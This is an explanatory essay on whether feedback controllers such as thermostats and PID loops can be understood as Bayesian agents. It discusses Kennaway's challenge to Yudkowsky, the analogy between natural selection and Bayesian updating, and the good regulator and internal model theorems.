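# Control systems and Bayesian reasoning: can feedback that never learns be explained in Bayesian terms?

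## What is a feedback controller, and what is a Bayesian agent?

A feedback controller is a device that measures a quantity, compares the measurement with a target value, and acts to reduce the difference. Thermostats and cruise controls are familiar examples. Others hold the voltage steady inside a computer's power supply or keep an aircraft level. A Bayesian agent is an idealised reasoner from probability theory and decision theory. It assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them by a fixed formula as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the best expected result.

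Both descriptions explain how something brings about one particular outcome out of many possible ones, though they seem to have little else in common. Some people hold that the Bayesian account covers every case. In 2009 Richard Kennaway, who had built a simulated walking robot out of simple controllers, asked them to explain the thermostat in Bayesian terms or to say why there is no such explanation. Whether there is one depends on exactly what a feedback controller and a Bayesian agent do.

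### The control loop

A house with a gas furnace and a thermostat in the living room is an example of a feedback control system. Engineers call the furnace and the house together the plant, meaning the thing under control. A sensor in the thermostat measures the temperature, p. The householder turns a dial to the wanted temperature, r, which is called the reference or set point. The difference between them, e = r − p, is the error. It determines the thermostat's output, o, which here is the command that opens or shuts the gas valve. A disturbance, d, is anything else that would change the temperature if the thermostat did nothing, such as heat leaking through the walls, wind, an open door or sunshine. The loop is the circle of causes in which the output warms the house, the sensor registers the warming, the error shrinks, and the output changes in turn.

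The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes one such house over a morning when the outdoor temperature stays at 50°F (10°C). The thermostat is set to 55°F overnight and 65°F from six o'clock. The furnace then runs until the room is slightly warmer than the setting, shuts off, starts again once the room has cooled to slightly below the setting, and repeats this cycle. The thermostat never measures the outdoor temperature or the rate at which the house loses heat, although these determine how long the furnace has to run.

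Strictly speaking, a controller holds its own measurement steady, and that measurement can differ from what the owner cares about. The chapter gives an example from one author's house, where new ovens stand against the other side of the wall that holds the thermostat. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the thermostat reads warm and the furnace stays off, so the author is cold in the study even though the controller is working correctly.

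A cruise control shows more clearly what the loop buys. The figures in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* are for a car on which each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill slope takes off 5 mph, ignoring the time the car needs to speed up or slow down. Suppose first that the device has no speedometer. It can only set the throttle from the reference, at r/10 degrees. With r = 65 this gives exactly 65 mph on the flat and 60 mph on a 1% slope. Engineers call this open-loop control. Now add the speedometer, and let the throttle be ten times the error:

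o = 10·(r − p)

Putting this into the equation for the car, p = 10·o − 5w, where w is the slope in percent, gives

p = (100·r − 5·w) / 101

The same slope now slows the car by about 0.05 mph, 101 times less than before. But on the flat, the car now does 64.4 mph instead of 65.

The comparison also changes if the car differs from the one the designer assumed. The open-loop device works on a flat road only because its designer built in the number 1/10, the exact inverse of the engine's 10 mph per degree of throttle. If the engine weakens so that each degree adds only 9 mph, the open-loop car slows to 58.5 mph, while the closed-loop car slows only from 64.4 to 64.3 mph. Engineers call a controller robust if it continues to perform well when the plant differs from the one it was designed for. Feedback provides a great deal of robustness with very little machinery.

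### On/off, proportional and PID rules

The thermostat's rule is the simplest in common use. It has two thresholds, T₁ and T₂, a little way apart:

- heater on if p < T₁
- heater off if p > T₂
- heater unchanged if p lies between them

The gap between the thresholds is the dead band. Without it, the heater would switch on and off with every small fluctuation in the reading. With T₁ = 20 and T₂ = 21 degrees, the heater in a room at 20.5 degrees may be on or off, depending on which threshold the temperature crossed last. So even this device stores one bit of information about the past.

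On/off control overreacts, because a tiny change in the error can swing the output across its whole range, and the temperature therefore keeps cycling. The proportional rule scales the response to the error instead:

o = c·(r − p)

The constant c is the gain. To see what the rule achieves, take a plant in which the output and the disturbance both push the quantity up or down:

dp/dt = k·o + d

Here k says how strongly the plant responds to the output. Substituting the rule for o, and holding r constant, gives an equation for the error alone:

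de/dt = −k·c·e − d

If d is constant too, the solution is

e(t) = −d/(kc) + [e(0) + d/(kc)]·exp(−kct)

When kc is positive, the second term decays at the rate kc, so a larger gain means a faster recovery. The first term remains, so the quantity settles at r + d/(kc). The designer has to get the sign right, because if kc is negative, as when a heater is wired backwards, the second term grows without limit.

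For example, if time is measured in hours and k = 1, c = 4, r = 20 and d = −2, the room loses two degrees an hour with the heating off. A room that starts at 15 degrees reaches 17.8 after a quarter of an hour and 19.4 after an hour, and it settles at 19.5. The error is then 0.5 and the output is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which exactly cancels the loss of 2. If the error were zero, there would be no output and the room would start to cool again. For the same reason, if the reference rises steadily by m degrees an hour and there is no disturbance, the room trails m/(kc) degrees behind it.

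Bechhoefer (2005), in *Feedback for physicists*, calls the shortfall "proportional droop". In his example, the droop appears even without an outside disturbance because the plant drifts back to zero by itself. The controlled quantity settles at c/(1 + c) of the reference, so only an infinite gain would eliminate the droop.

Raising the gain helps up to a point, then does harm. The controller responds to sensor noise as well as to real changes in the quantity, so a high gain feeds more noise into the plant. Delay also causes trouble. When a correction takes effect late, a high-gain controller keeps pushing after the error is gone, overshoots, then overcorrects in the other direction, which can lead to growing oscillations. Bechhoefer points out that this happens even with the simplest plants. In the room above, a delay of more than about 24 minutes between measurement and effect would be enough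 to cause it.

A better cure for the offset is to add a second term, proportional to the accumulated error:

o = c·e + g·∫e dt

The room can settle only where e = 0, because any constant error would keep the integral, and therefore the output, growing. With g = 4 in the example, the room starts again from 15 degrees, passes 20 after about 38 minutes, overshoots to 20.4, and returns to within 0.05 degrees of the reference by the end of the third hour. The running total of error settles at 0.5, and g times this total supplies the output of 2 that the proportional term could supply only if some error remained. If the night turns colder and d falls to −3, the total rises to 0.75 and the error returns to zero.

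The full PID rule (for proportional, integral, derivative) has one further term, which responds to how fast the error is changing:

o = c·e + g·∫e dt + h·de/dt

The last term, the derivative, amounts to a straight-line extrapolation of the error a short way ahead. *Control Fundamentals*, a set of engineering course notes, shows its use on a different plant, a frictionless sliding block with a thruster that pushes it back to a mark. Under the proportional rule alone, the block swings back and forth across the mark forever. The derivative term acts like a shock absorber and brings it to rest. If a constant force d also pushes on the block, it comes to rest a distance d/c from the mark, and the integral term then moves it to the mark, provided the gains keep the loop stable. More than 95% of control loops in the process industries use PID control, and most of those omit the derivative term.

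None of these rules changes c, g or h. Someone chooses the gains beforehand, and not always from a theory of the plant. *Control Fundamentals* describes the Ziegler–Nichols method, in which the engineer makes a step change to the plant's input, measures the delay before the output responds and the lag of the response, and looks up the gains in a short table. For a plant with unit gain, a lag of 60 minutes and a delay of 6 minutes, the recommended proportional gain for a PID controller is 1.2 × 60/6 = 12. The controller keeps that gain until an engineer changes it.

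### What a Bayesian agent does

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis it entertains before the evidence is in. When evidence E arrives it replaces the prior probability of each hypothesis H with a posterior, according to Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H)·P(H) / P(E)

In words, a hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it made the evidence more likely than the evidence was overall.

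Suppose a Bayesian agent controls the heating and thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has left a window open. It then sees the temperature fall by half a degree in ten minutes. It assigns such a fall a probability of 0.9 if a window is open and 0.1 if the windows are shut. The overall probability of the fall is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the posterior probability of an open window is 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. If the temperature falls by the same amount in the next ten minutes, and the two falls are independent given whether a window is open, the probability rises to about 95%.

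Probabilities do not by themselves settle what to do. For that the agent also needs utilities, numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be, and it picks the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(H | E)·U(a, H)

The sum runs over the hypotheses. Suppose the agent must choose between high heat and normal heat. High heat with the windows shut wastes fuel and has a utility of −1. Normal heat with a window open leaves everyone cold and has a utility of −3. The other two combinations have a utility of 0. Under the prior, the expected utility is −0.8 for high heat and −0.6 for normal heat, so the agent leaves the heating alone. After the first fall in temperature, the expected utilities are about −0.3 and −2.1, so the agent turns the heating up.

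A proportional controller in the same room would also turn the heating up. The reading drops by half a degree, the error grows by half a degree, and with c = 4 the output rises by 2. It would do the same whether the cause was a window, a change in the wind or a fault in the sensor, because its rule doesn't represent causes. The Bayesian agent distinguishes between these causes when it has separate hypotheses for them. Instead of a gain, it needs a prior, a probability of each reading under each hypothesis, and a set of utilities.

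Heating a house involves a long series of choices, and what the agent does now affects what it will see next. The agent therefore has to choose a policy, a rule that specifies what to do after every possible history of observations. Given a prior and a way of measuring losses, the policy with the lowest expected loss is the Bayes-optimal one. It need not look complicated from outside, and under some assumptions it is a fixed rule of the kind described above.

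### Two senses of "updating"

A controller can update in two ways. State updating means changing a stored quantity, such as a running total of error, as measurements arrive. Rule updating means changing the control rule itself, for instance its gains, in light of experience. The most common industrial controller does state updating but not rule updating, so the difference between a Bayesian agent and a controller is not simply that the agent updates and the controller doesn't.

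| Device | What it stores from past measurements | What experience changes in its rule |
|---|---|---|
| On/off thermostat with a dead band | One bit: heater on or off | Nothing |
| Proportional controller | Nothing | Nothing |
| PID controller | The running total of error, and enough of the recent past to compute a rate of change | Nothing |
| Adaptive controller | Whatever the controller inside it stores, plus what it needs to adjust the gains | The gains |

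The adaptive controller in the last row is for plants that change too much for one set of gains, such as an aircraft that gets lighter as it burns fuel. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, describe it as an ordinary feedback loop plus a second loop that monitors the first and adjusts its parameters. Learning thermostats are slightly different because they learn the reference, and the rule that turns the furnace on and off can stay the same. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes them as using a motion detector to work out when people are at home and what temperature they will want.

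The line between state and rule is partly a matter of convention. An adaptive controller can be described as one larger, fixed rule whose stored quantities include the gains. A Bayesian agent can be described the same way, since its posterior changes while Bayes' rule and its utilities stay fixed. But if the agent's hypotheses include different values of k, the strength of the plant's response, experience will change how hard it pushes for a given error. A PID controller always pushes equally hard when the error, its running total and its rate of change are the same. The simplest convention is to count gains and thresholds as the rule, and whatever the rule operates on as the state.

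In these terms, the simple thermostat barely updates its state and never updates its rule, while a PID controller updates only its state. This somewhat affects how hard Kennaway's question is. Someone looking for a posterior inside a PID controller can at least point to the running total, which rises when the night turns colder and falls when it turns milder. A proportional controller keeps nothing from one moment to the next except the reference and the gain, which were both set before the first measurement.

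## Why were thermostats offered as a counterexample?

A proportional controller repeatedly performs one subtraction and one multiplication, so there are very few places where any Bayesian reasoning could occur. This makes it a good test of a view that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, put forward in 2008, the year before Kennaway's challenge. Yudkowsky claimed that anything good at finding the truth has a Bayesian structure, even if it doesn't look Bayesian.

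### Yudkowsky's claim

In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008), Yudkowsky compares minds to heat engines and argues from physics that nobody can form accurate beliefs about something without observing it. He connects the two through mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. Someone who knew how the molecules of a gas were moving could use that knowledge to turn some of the gas's heat into work. A mind that could gain this knowledge without interacting with the gas would break the second law of thermodynamics.

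A day later, Yudkowsky's *Searching for Bayes-Structure* extended the argument to thinking in general. If a mind has no mutual information with some part of its surroundings and later has ten bits, it must have encountered evidence in between and, at least some of the time, revised its beliefs in the direction that Bayes' rule requires. Yudkowsky concluded that every part of a thought process that helps find the truth must have at least a little Bayesian structure, though this may be "only apparent in the context of surrounding processes". In a later interview with the journalist Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky described Bayes' theorem as a kind of second law of thermodynamics for cognition.

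The physics supports less than this. It does require the mind to interact with what it knows about, but moving "in the right direction" is a weak condition. In the earlier example of the open window, Bayes' rule raised the probability from 20% to 69%, but an agent that raised it to 21% or 99% would also have moved in the right direction. Even a thermometer gains mutual information with a room, because heat flows into it.

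Both posts are also about beliefs, whereas a thermostat succeeds by changing the world. In 2008, one reader asked about the other half of cognition, acting to reach goals. Someone answered that an agent creates mutual information between its utility function and the world. Another commenter objected that the term "mutual information" doesn't apply, because a utility function is not a probability distribution.

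The second law doesn't close this gap. Yudkowsky illustrated the law with a refrigerator, in which a machine X acts on a subsystem Y that may be in any of four states. X always starts in state 1. After the two interact, Y is always in state 1, and X is in state 2, 4, 6 or 8, depending on where Y began. X has forced Y into a single state despite starting with no information about it. The second law requires only that X's range of possible states widens as Y's narrows. X's final state does record where Y began, but nothing in the example uses that record.

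Kennaway took Yudkowsky's essays on Bayes to make the broader claim that Bayesian reasoning is the essence of all successful action. On this reading, anything that reliably steers the world into a narrow set of outcomes does so by something like Bayes' rule. That would include a thermostat, which reliably steers a room into a narrow range of temperatures.

### Kennaway's argument

Kennaway read those essays with a different theory of behaviour in mind. William Powers, a control engineer, had proposed that control systems produce everything an organism does, each acting to keep some perception at a target value. Kennaway built the simulated robot on this theory. The six-legged version has 44 proportional controllers. It walks over uneven ground, finds food from differences in scent between its antennae, and stays upright in a simulated wind that it cannot sense. The control program has no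 variable for the wind or for hills, yet people who watch the robot go round the side of a hill tend to think it planned the route.

Kennaway set out the challenge in two online posts in 2009. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Controllers reliably hold a quantity near a target value in spite of disturbances.
2. The simplest ones have no model of the plant or of themselves, no measurement of the disturbances, no predictions and no prior, and they do not learn.
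3. Nothing without these can be reasoning in a Bayesian way.

Therefore, reliable success does not require Bayesian reasoning.

Looking inside the device provides the main evidence for the list of missing parts, but the way controllers fail also supports it. In one of Kennaway's puzzles, a thermostat turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21, and it is 10 degrees outside. A candle placed nearby keeps the thermostat five degrees warmer than the room. The thermostat still cycles between 20 and 21 degrees, so the room cycles between 15 and 16. The householder with ovens behind the thermostat had the same problem. In another of Kennaway's puzzles, a cruise control fails to disengage when the driver brakes gently, so it opens the throttle further and holds the speed until something breaks. Both controllers keep applying their rules, whereas a Bayesian agent that had a hypothesis about candles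 or brakes could come to suspect the cause.

Some readers disputed the list. One thought that the sign of the gain was already a very simple model of the plant, and others saw "implicit" models elsewhere in the device, which Kennaway rejected. But Kennaway accepted that many controllers contain models and that engineers often use Bayesian methods to design them. The argument needs only one controller that works without them, because it disputes the claim that controllers must rely on them.

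A thermostat is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim if the Bayesian structure has to be inside the thing that succeeds. But his wording also allows for structure that appears only in the surrounding processes, and people designed, tested and installed the thermostat. This makes the claim harder to refute, since its defenders can always look for the reasoning in an earlier process. Yudkowsky guarded against this to some extent by insisting that calling a process Bayesian explains nothing unless you know how the probabilities flow through it. Kennaway likewise asked for a mathematical treatment of the particular case.

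### Did the designer do the reasoning?

Several readers said that the designer had already processed the evidence and that the thermostat only runs the stored result. One of them argued that if someone who understands a task gives instructions to an assistant, and the assistant succeeds by following them blindly, the success still depends on that understanding. The same is true if the instructions grow into a set of simple rules for many situations, and replacing the assistant with a machine that follows those rules seems to change nothing important. People also rely on "cached" decisions of this kind. In a familiar situation, a careful reasoner repeats the action that worked before without redoing the calculation, and the action is still rational.

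Another reader taught sailing. Beginners steer either too timidly, so the boat stays off course, or too forcefully, so it swings past the course and they have to correct it the other way. In control terms, their gain is wrong, and they correct it as they learn how the boat responds. The reader preferred to start them in small boats, which react faster and so provide the evidence sooner.

The sailors show that a good gain must have a source, but unlike a thermostat, they change their rule with practice. The comparison with a cached decision has a similar weakness, because a person can reconsider an old decision when something looks wrong and a simple thermostat can't.

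Kennaway answered that the finished mechanism "screens off" the process that produced it. The phrase comes from probability theory. A fact A screens off B from C if, for someone who already knows A, learning B does not change the probability of C. Here that means:

P(behaviour | rule, surroundings, design history) = P(behaviour | rule, surroundings)

In the same room, two thermostats that both switch at 20 and 21 degrees turn the heater on and off at the same moments, even if an engineer calculated the thresholds for one and the other's came from a misprint in a manual. Kennaway added that designers are sometimes wrong about how their own inventions work, but that the inventions work anyway.

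Screening off means only that the designer's influence on a thermostat's behaviour all passes through its rule. The designer still caused the rule, so one defender of the designer's role was wrong to object that a thermostat completely screened off from its designer would lose access to its rules. The same defender made a better objection, that a human reasoner also succeeds only through actions, whatever thinking led to them. This is true of any single action. But when someone keeps choosing well in new situations, luck becomes unlikely and their reasoning explains the success better. Similarly, the fact that most thermostats on the market work needs an explanation outside the thermostats.

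By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed about what happens when somebody designs a thermostat and switches it on. One side had been explaining why the controller exists, and the other how it works once built. The error equation in the earlier room example explains how the controller works, and it holds no matter who chose the gain c. It doesn't explain why c is 4 and not −4, which depends on somebody having known, or found out, that heaters warm rooms.

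The designer may not need to know much more than that. Suppose the room loses two degrees an hour, the owner will accept a final error of up to one degree, and each correction takes effect after six minutes. The proportional controller then meets the owner's limit for any value of kc from 2 to about 15.7, above which the oscillations grow. With c = 4, k can be anything from 0.5 to about 3.9. The only knowledge stored in the device is the sign of k and its rough size. A Bayesian calculation could supply both, and so could an engineer who turned a knob until the temperature stayed within the owner's limit.

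Another reader, remembering a parent's old van whose cruise control failed on steep hills, offered a related explanation. The reader suggested that some real situations stay within a narrow enough range, enough of the time, for a fixed rule to work without taking account of all the evidence. This explains a good deal, and it also helps explain when such rules will fail. The candle is a clearer example of failure than the van, because the heater has power to spare and the controller lacks only a way to detect the candle. If the textbook car's throttle opens no further than 10 degrees, however, the car cannot hold 65 mph on a slope steeper than 7%, and a Bayesian agent controlling the same throttle would slow down too.

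A rule can suit a narrow range of conditions even if no one has reasoned about that range. Steve Rayhawk, who also replied to Kennaway, made the stronger claim that under certain assumptions a PID rule is exactly what an ideal Bayesian would choose.

### Is evolution a Bayesian designer?

Nobody designed the controllers in living things, such as the one that keeps a mammal's body temperature steady. Those who defend the designer reply say that evolution takes the designer's place, processing evidence slowly and crudely. A similar exchange followed Yudkowsky's post in 2008. One reader pointed out that genes might supply a growing brain with accurate beliefs, so that its owner would know things without having inferred them. Another answered that natural selection is itself a process of Bayesian inference.

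There is an exact mathematical basis for this answer. Biologists often model selection with the replicator equation. Let xᵢ be the share of a population that belongs to type i, and let wᵢ be the fitness of that type, here the average number of offspring per member. The type's share of the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ·wᵢ / w̄

where w̄ is the mean fitness of the whole population. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently pointed out that Bayes' rule has the same form. The idea was already in circulation, since John Baez records in *information geometry 8* having learned it from Chris Lee in December 2006.

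| Natural selection | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Share of type i, xᵢ | Prior, P(Hᵢ) |
| Fitness of type i, wᵢ | Probability of the evidence under the hypothesis, P(E given Hᵢ) |
| Mean fitness, w̄ | Overall probability of the evidence, P(E) |
| Share in the next generation, xᵢ′ | Posterior, P(Hᵢ given E) |

Suppose that 20% of animals shiver when they are cold, and the other 80% shiver when they are hot, like a heater wired backwards. Those that shiver when cold leave nine offspring each, and the others leave one. The mean fitness is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so the animals that shiver when cold make up 1.8/2.6, or about 69%, of the next generation, and about 95% of the one after that. These figures match those for the open window, because there too the evidence favoured one hypothesis by nine to one. In this population, selection sets the sign of the gain, as an engineer would for a heater.

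Harper and Shalizi both treat Bayesian updating as only a special case of the replicator equation, which is one limit of the match. In Bayes' rule, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis does not depend on how probable the other hypotheses are, whereas fitness can depend on the make-up of the whole population. For example, if each of two types does better when it is rare, selection can hold both at 50% indefinitely. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) also calls the replicator equation more general because fitness can depend on the population in this way.

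The shared form also does not make selection a kind of reasoning. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, notes that many systems follow the same equation without inferring anything. For example, if two savings accounts have different interest rates, each account's share of the combined balance changes every year by the formula above.

Harper has a further reason for calling selection a form of inference. Some populations have a stable mix of types, x̂, that selection restores after a small disturbance. In the continuous-time version of the equation, a population close to this mix moves so that the quantity

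D = Σ x̂ᵢ·log(x̂ᵢ/xᵢ)

keeps falling. Statisticians know D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence and use it to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another, such as an estimate from the truth. Harper accordingly gives x̂ the role of the true distribution. But x̂ is only the state in which the population comes to rest, and to treat it as a truth that the population discovers is to assume the analogy already.

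Mutation is a more serious problem for the claim that evolution reasons as a designer would. Under the replicator equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, just as a hypothesis with a prior of zero never gains any probability. The equation can therefore explain how shivering in the cold spreads, but not how it first appears. Shalizi's comparison covers only selection, not the mutation that produces new types.

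When mutation enters the model, each round of selection needs a second step:

xᵢ(next) = Σⱼ x̃ⱼ·Qⱼᵢ

Here x̃ⱼ is the share of type j after selection, and Qⱼᵢ is the fraction of type j's offspring that are type i. If 1% of the offspring of each kind of animal mutate into the other kind, the animals that shiver when hot never die out, but level off at about 1.1% of each generation. By contrast, a Bayesian who kept receiving the same evidence would push the probability of the wrong hypothesis towards zero.

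Iacovacci concludes that the analogy with Bayes' rule fails here. It can be saved with a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical method for tracking something that changes over time. Iacovacci reports that Akyıldız matched selection with mutation to the calculations in this model, so a Bayesian using it would reproduce the 1.1%. But this Bayesian would have to believe that the right way to shiver switches at random in 1% of generations, which is false in a constant environment.

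Iacovacci prefers to compare evolution to a series of experiments. A mutant offspring and its parent differ by one mutation and live in the same environment, so the difference in their fitness measures the effect of the mutation. Iacovacci works this out only for asexual organisms with a single set of genes, in an unchanging environment. Still, it means that one can think of evolution as processing evidence without thinking of it as Bayesian.

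The match with Bayes' rule is exact only for an infinite population. In a real one, chance also matters, since a predator may eat the first animal to carry a useful mutation. *Bayes and Darwin* (Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, 2022) also compares the two theories for finite populations, using the Wright–Fisher model, in which each member of a new generation draws its parent at random, with odds that depend on fitness. The paper shows that this model is equivalent to a particle filter, a program that keeps a limited sample of hypotheses and redraws the sample as evidence comes in. A finite population would then approximate a Bayesian calculation, and smaller populations would do so less accurately.

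Researchers still interpret the replicator equation in Bayesian terms. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) treats the equation as performing a Bayesian update, and contrasts this with models in which the players themselves are Bayesians. In one such model, players in a repeated game infer an opponent's strategy from its moves, while selection acts on the players as usual. Unlike these players, the shivering animals never revise anything. The make-up of their population changes, but each animal shivers by the same rule all its life.

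Kennaway did not object to Bayesian analyses of evolution and expected there to be some. But a physiologist who wants to know how a mammal stays warm still has to find the sensors, the muscles and the rule that connects them.

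## Must a working controller contain a model?

Kennaway's argument requires that some controllers work without a model. If the body's controller is one of these, it consists of sensors, muscles and a rule, with no model of the body or the weather. Several readers thought a controller could not work without a model, and two well-known theorems seem to support them, but much of the disagreement was about what "model" means.

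### What counts as a model

Kennaway used "model" as engineers do in model-based control. A controller contains a model if it has internal signals that relate to one another in the same way as the corresponding properties of the outside world. One reader gave the example of the Smith predictor, which engineers use when corrections take effect late. It includes a simulation of the system being controlled. In a room with a slow heater, the simulated temperature responds to the controller's output as the real one does, but without the delay. The controller acts on the simulated temperature and corrects it using the late reading from the real room. Kennaway agreed that this was a model. Inside the controller, one quantity stands for the temperature, another stands for the heat, and a number relates them as k does in the real room.

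A proportional controller has nothing of this kind, but Kennaway's critics counted the sign and size of its gain as an implicit model of the room. The gain does have to suit the room, as the earlier limits on k showed. This helps predict where the device will work, but gives no reason to expect any further part inside it.

The gain alone doesn't determine k. A designer will choose c = 4 to make errors decay at a rate of 4 per hour if k is 1, or at 8 per hour if k is 2. Steve Rayhawk, who defended implicit models, accepted the general point that to read a model of the plant out of a linear controller, one must first assume what signals the controller has to follow and how heavily to weight each kind of error.

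Another reader proposed a much broader definition, under which a controller has a model whenever it shares mutual information with its surroundings, meaning that someone who had the controller could describe the surroundings in a shorter message. By this standard a thermometer contains a model of the room. Kennaway replied that one might as well call a hammer a model of a nail, but conceded that the bent metal strip in a thermostat could count as a trivial model of a single number, the temperature. However, the same strip can be used in a thermometer, which controls nothing. The thermostat works because of the rule "on below T₁, off above T₂", which doesn't correspond to anything in its surroundings.

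| Meaning of "model" | Thermometer | Proportional controller | Smith predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal quantities that relate to one another as outside quantities do | No | No | Yes |
| A gain whose sign and size suit the plant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual information with the surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One critic asked what difference it would make to believe that thermostats have no models. Kennaway answered that the belief changes what one expects to find inside a mechanism that behaves in a complex and apparently purposeful way. Someone who doesn't hold it expects to find a computer. But if a suitable gain counts as a model, then every working controller contains a model almost by definition, because a controller with an unsuitable gain doesn't work, and a physiologist who learns this has nothing further to look for. The claim that every working controller contains a model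 is therefore informative only in Kennaway's sense of "model", and the theorems have to support it in that sense.

### The good regulator theorem

The older theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that regulation requires making a model. They inferred from this that a brain, so far as it keeps its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

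Their proof concerns a single act of regulation with three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which depends on both:

Z = ψ(R, S)

Each state of the system has a fixed probability. A set of conditional probabilities, P(R | S), describes the regulator by giving the chance of each action in each state. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

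H(Z) = −Σ P(z)·log₂ P(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and one bit when there are two equally likely outcomes.

For example, suppose that cold, mild and hot weather are equally likely, and that a regulator can turn on a heater, turn on a fan, or leave both off. The room then turns out as follows:

| Weather (S) | Heater on | Both off | Fan on |
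|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Comfortable | Cold | Cold |
| Mild | Hot | Comfortable | Comfortable |
| Hot | Hot | Hot | Comfortable |

Suppose a regulator turns on the fan in hot weather and leaves both the fan and the heater off in mild weather. In cold weather, it tosses a coin to decide whether to turn on the heater or leave both off. The room is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and cold with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits.

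The proof relies on the concavity of entropy, which here means that entropy falls when unequal probabilities become more unequal. Let two outcomes have probabilities a and b, with a at least as large as b, and move an amount δ from the less likely outcome to the more likely one. The entropy changes at the rate

dH/dδ = log₂[(b − δ)/(a + δ)]

This is negative for any positive δ, because the fraction is below 1. The coin-tossing regulator can therefore do better by moving probability from "cold" to "comfortable". If it always turns on the heater in cold weather, the room is always comfortable and the entropy is zero. A regulator can improve in this way whenever its actions in a single state lead to different outcomes. So under an optimal regulator, each state of the system leads to only one outcome.

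An optimal regulator can still toss a coin in mild weather, since leaving both devices off and using the fan are equally comfortable. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex and remove the coin. The result has exactly one action for each state:

R = h(S)

Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. They call this regulator a model because its actions correspond to those states through the mapping h. They acknowledge that a regulator that isn't a model may do equally well, but it will be more complex than necessary.

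### Why the theorem falls short of its title

In the example, h is a list with three entries: heater for cold weather, both off for mild weather, and fan for hot weather. It contains no quantities that behave like a room. Erdogan's *Good regulator theorem* (2021) points out that the "model" is what reinforcement learning researchers would call a policy for a one-step problem. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), notes that a regulator that merely copied a complicated system's state to its output would also count as a model. He thought the original paper might have the "most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". John Baez argued in 2016 that it was unclear whether the paper proved what it set out to prove, and he could only guess at the core of the theorem.

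The list need not distinguish between the states at all. One optimal regulator in the example uses the fan in both mild and hot weather, so its actions don't reveal which of the two it is. A more extreme case is a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees in all weather unless the heater or fan is on, when its temperature varies with the weather. The simplest optimal regulator always leaves both off. This regulator carries no information about the weather, but it satisfies the theorem because a constant function is still a deterministic function of S. Alfred Harwood, who has written explanations of this theorem and of the internal model principle, thinks it makes little sense to call such a regulator a model.

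Kennaway also objected to using entropy as the measure of success. A thermostat that holds a room at 40 degrees when the owner wants 25 can produce just as low an entropy as one that holds it at 25. Harwood replied that a narrow spread of outcomes is often necessary for reaching a goal, even if it isn't sufficient. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it leaves out the reference temperature, which is the main thing a householder sets.

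The theorem's assumptions about what the regulator can observe matter more for the thermostat. The probabilities P(R | S) allow the regulator to respond to the exact state of the system. Wentworth points out that Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator that has only an input related to S, then prove their result for one that has access to S itself, without mentioning the change. If the input determines S, a version of the proof still works, but it shows only that the best regulator acts as if it first worked out S and then chose an action. The regulator may get from input to action in some other way, and Wentworth had to add conditions to obtain a theorem in which it must store a model.

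Harwood introduced the theorem with a thermostat that measures fluctuations in the outdoor temperature, S. Kennaway objected that a real thermostat measures the room temperature, which is the outcome Z. The room and the heater affect each other in a loop, whereas in the theorem causation runs only one way, from S to R and from both to Z. Harwood suggested cutting the loop into a series of moments, each with its own S, R and Z. Kennaway disliked this because time is continuous, though short steps seem harmless when a room's temperature changes so slowly. But another reader pointed out that each action would still depend on the previous outcome, not on the present disturbance S.

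Conant and Ashby had considered devices of this kind, which they called error-controlled. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools, but the blood has to cool first. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold before the blood is affected, and its blood temperature rises without falling beforehand. They called this cause-controlled regulation. They judged error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since it can never bring the entropy of the outcome to zero, and from then on dealt mainly with cause control.

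They added that the theorem also covers error control. But the proof picks the best action for each state separately, and a device can carry out those choices only if its measurements identify the state. A thermostat's measurements don't, because the same reading of 19 degrees can come from a cold night with the heater on or a mild night with the heater off. The theorem therefore doesn't constrain what a thermostat contains. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, proved a different result, in which the model is part of an observer's interpretation of the agent.

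### The internal model principle

In 1976 Francis and Wonham presented a result from control theory that deals directly with feedback, the internal model principle. They presented it for linear systems, in which effects add up and are proportional to their causes. It concerns controllers that eventually bring the error to zero for a whole class of disturbances, and still do so when the plant changes slightly. Francis and Wonham proved that such a controller must measure the controlled quantity and must contain, within the feedback loop, a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

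This generating process can be imaginary. It describes a class of signals by an equation they all satisfy. Every constant disturbance d satisfies d′ = 0, and every sine wave d of frequency ω satisfies d″ = −ω²·d, where d′ is the rate at which d changes and d″ is the rate at which d′ changes.

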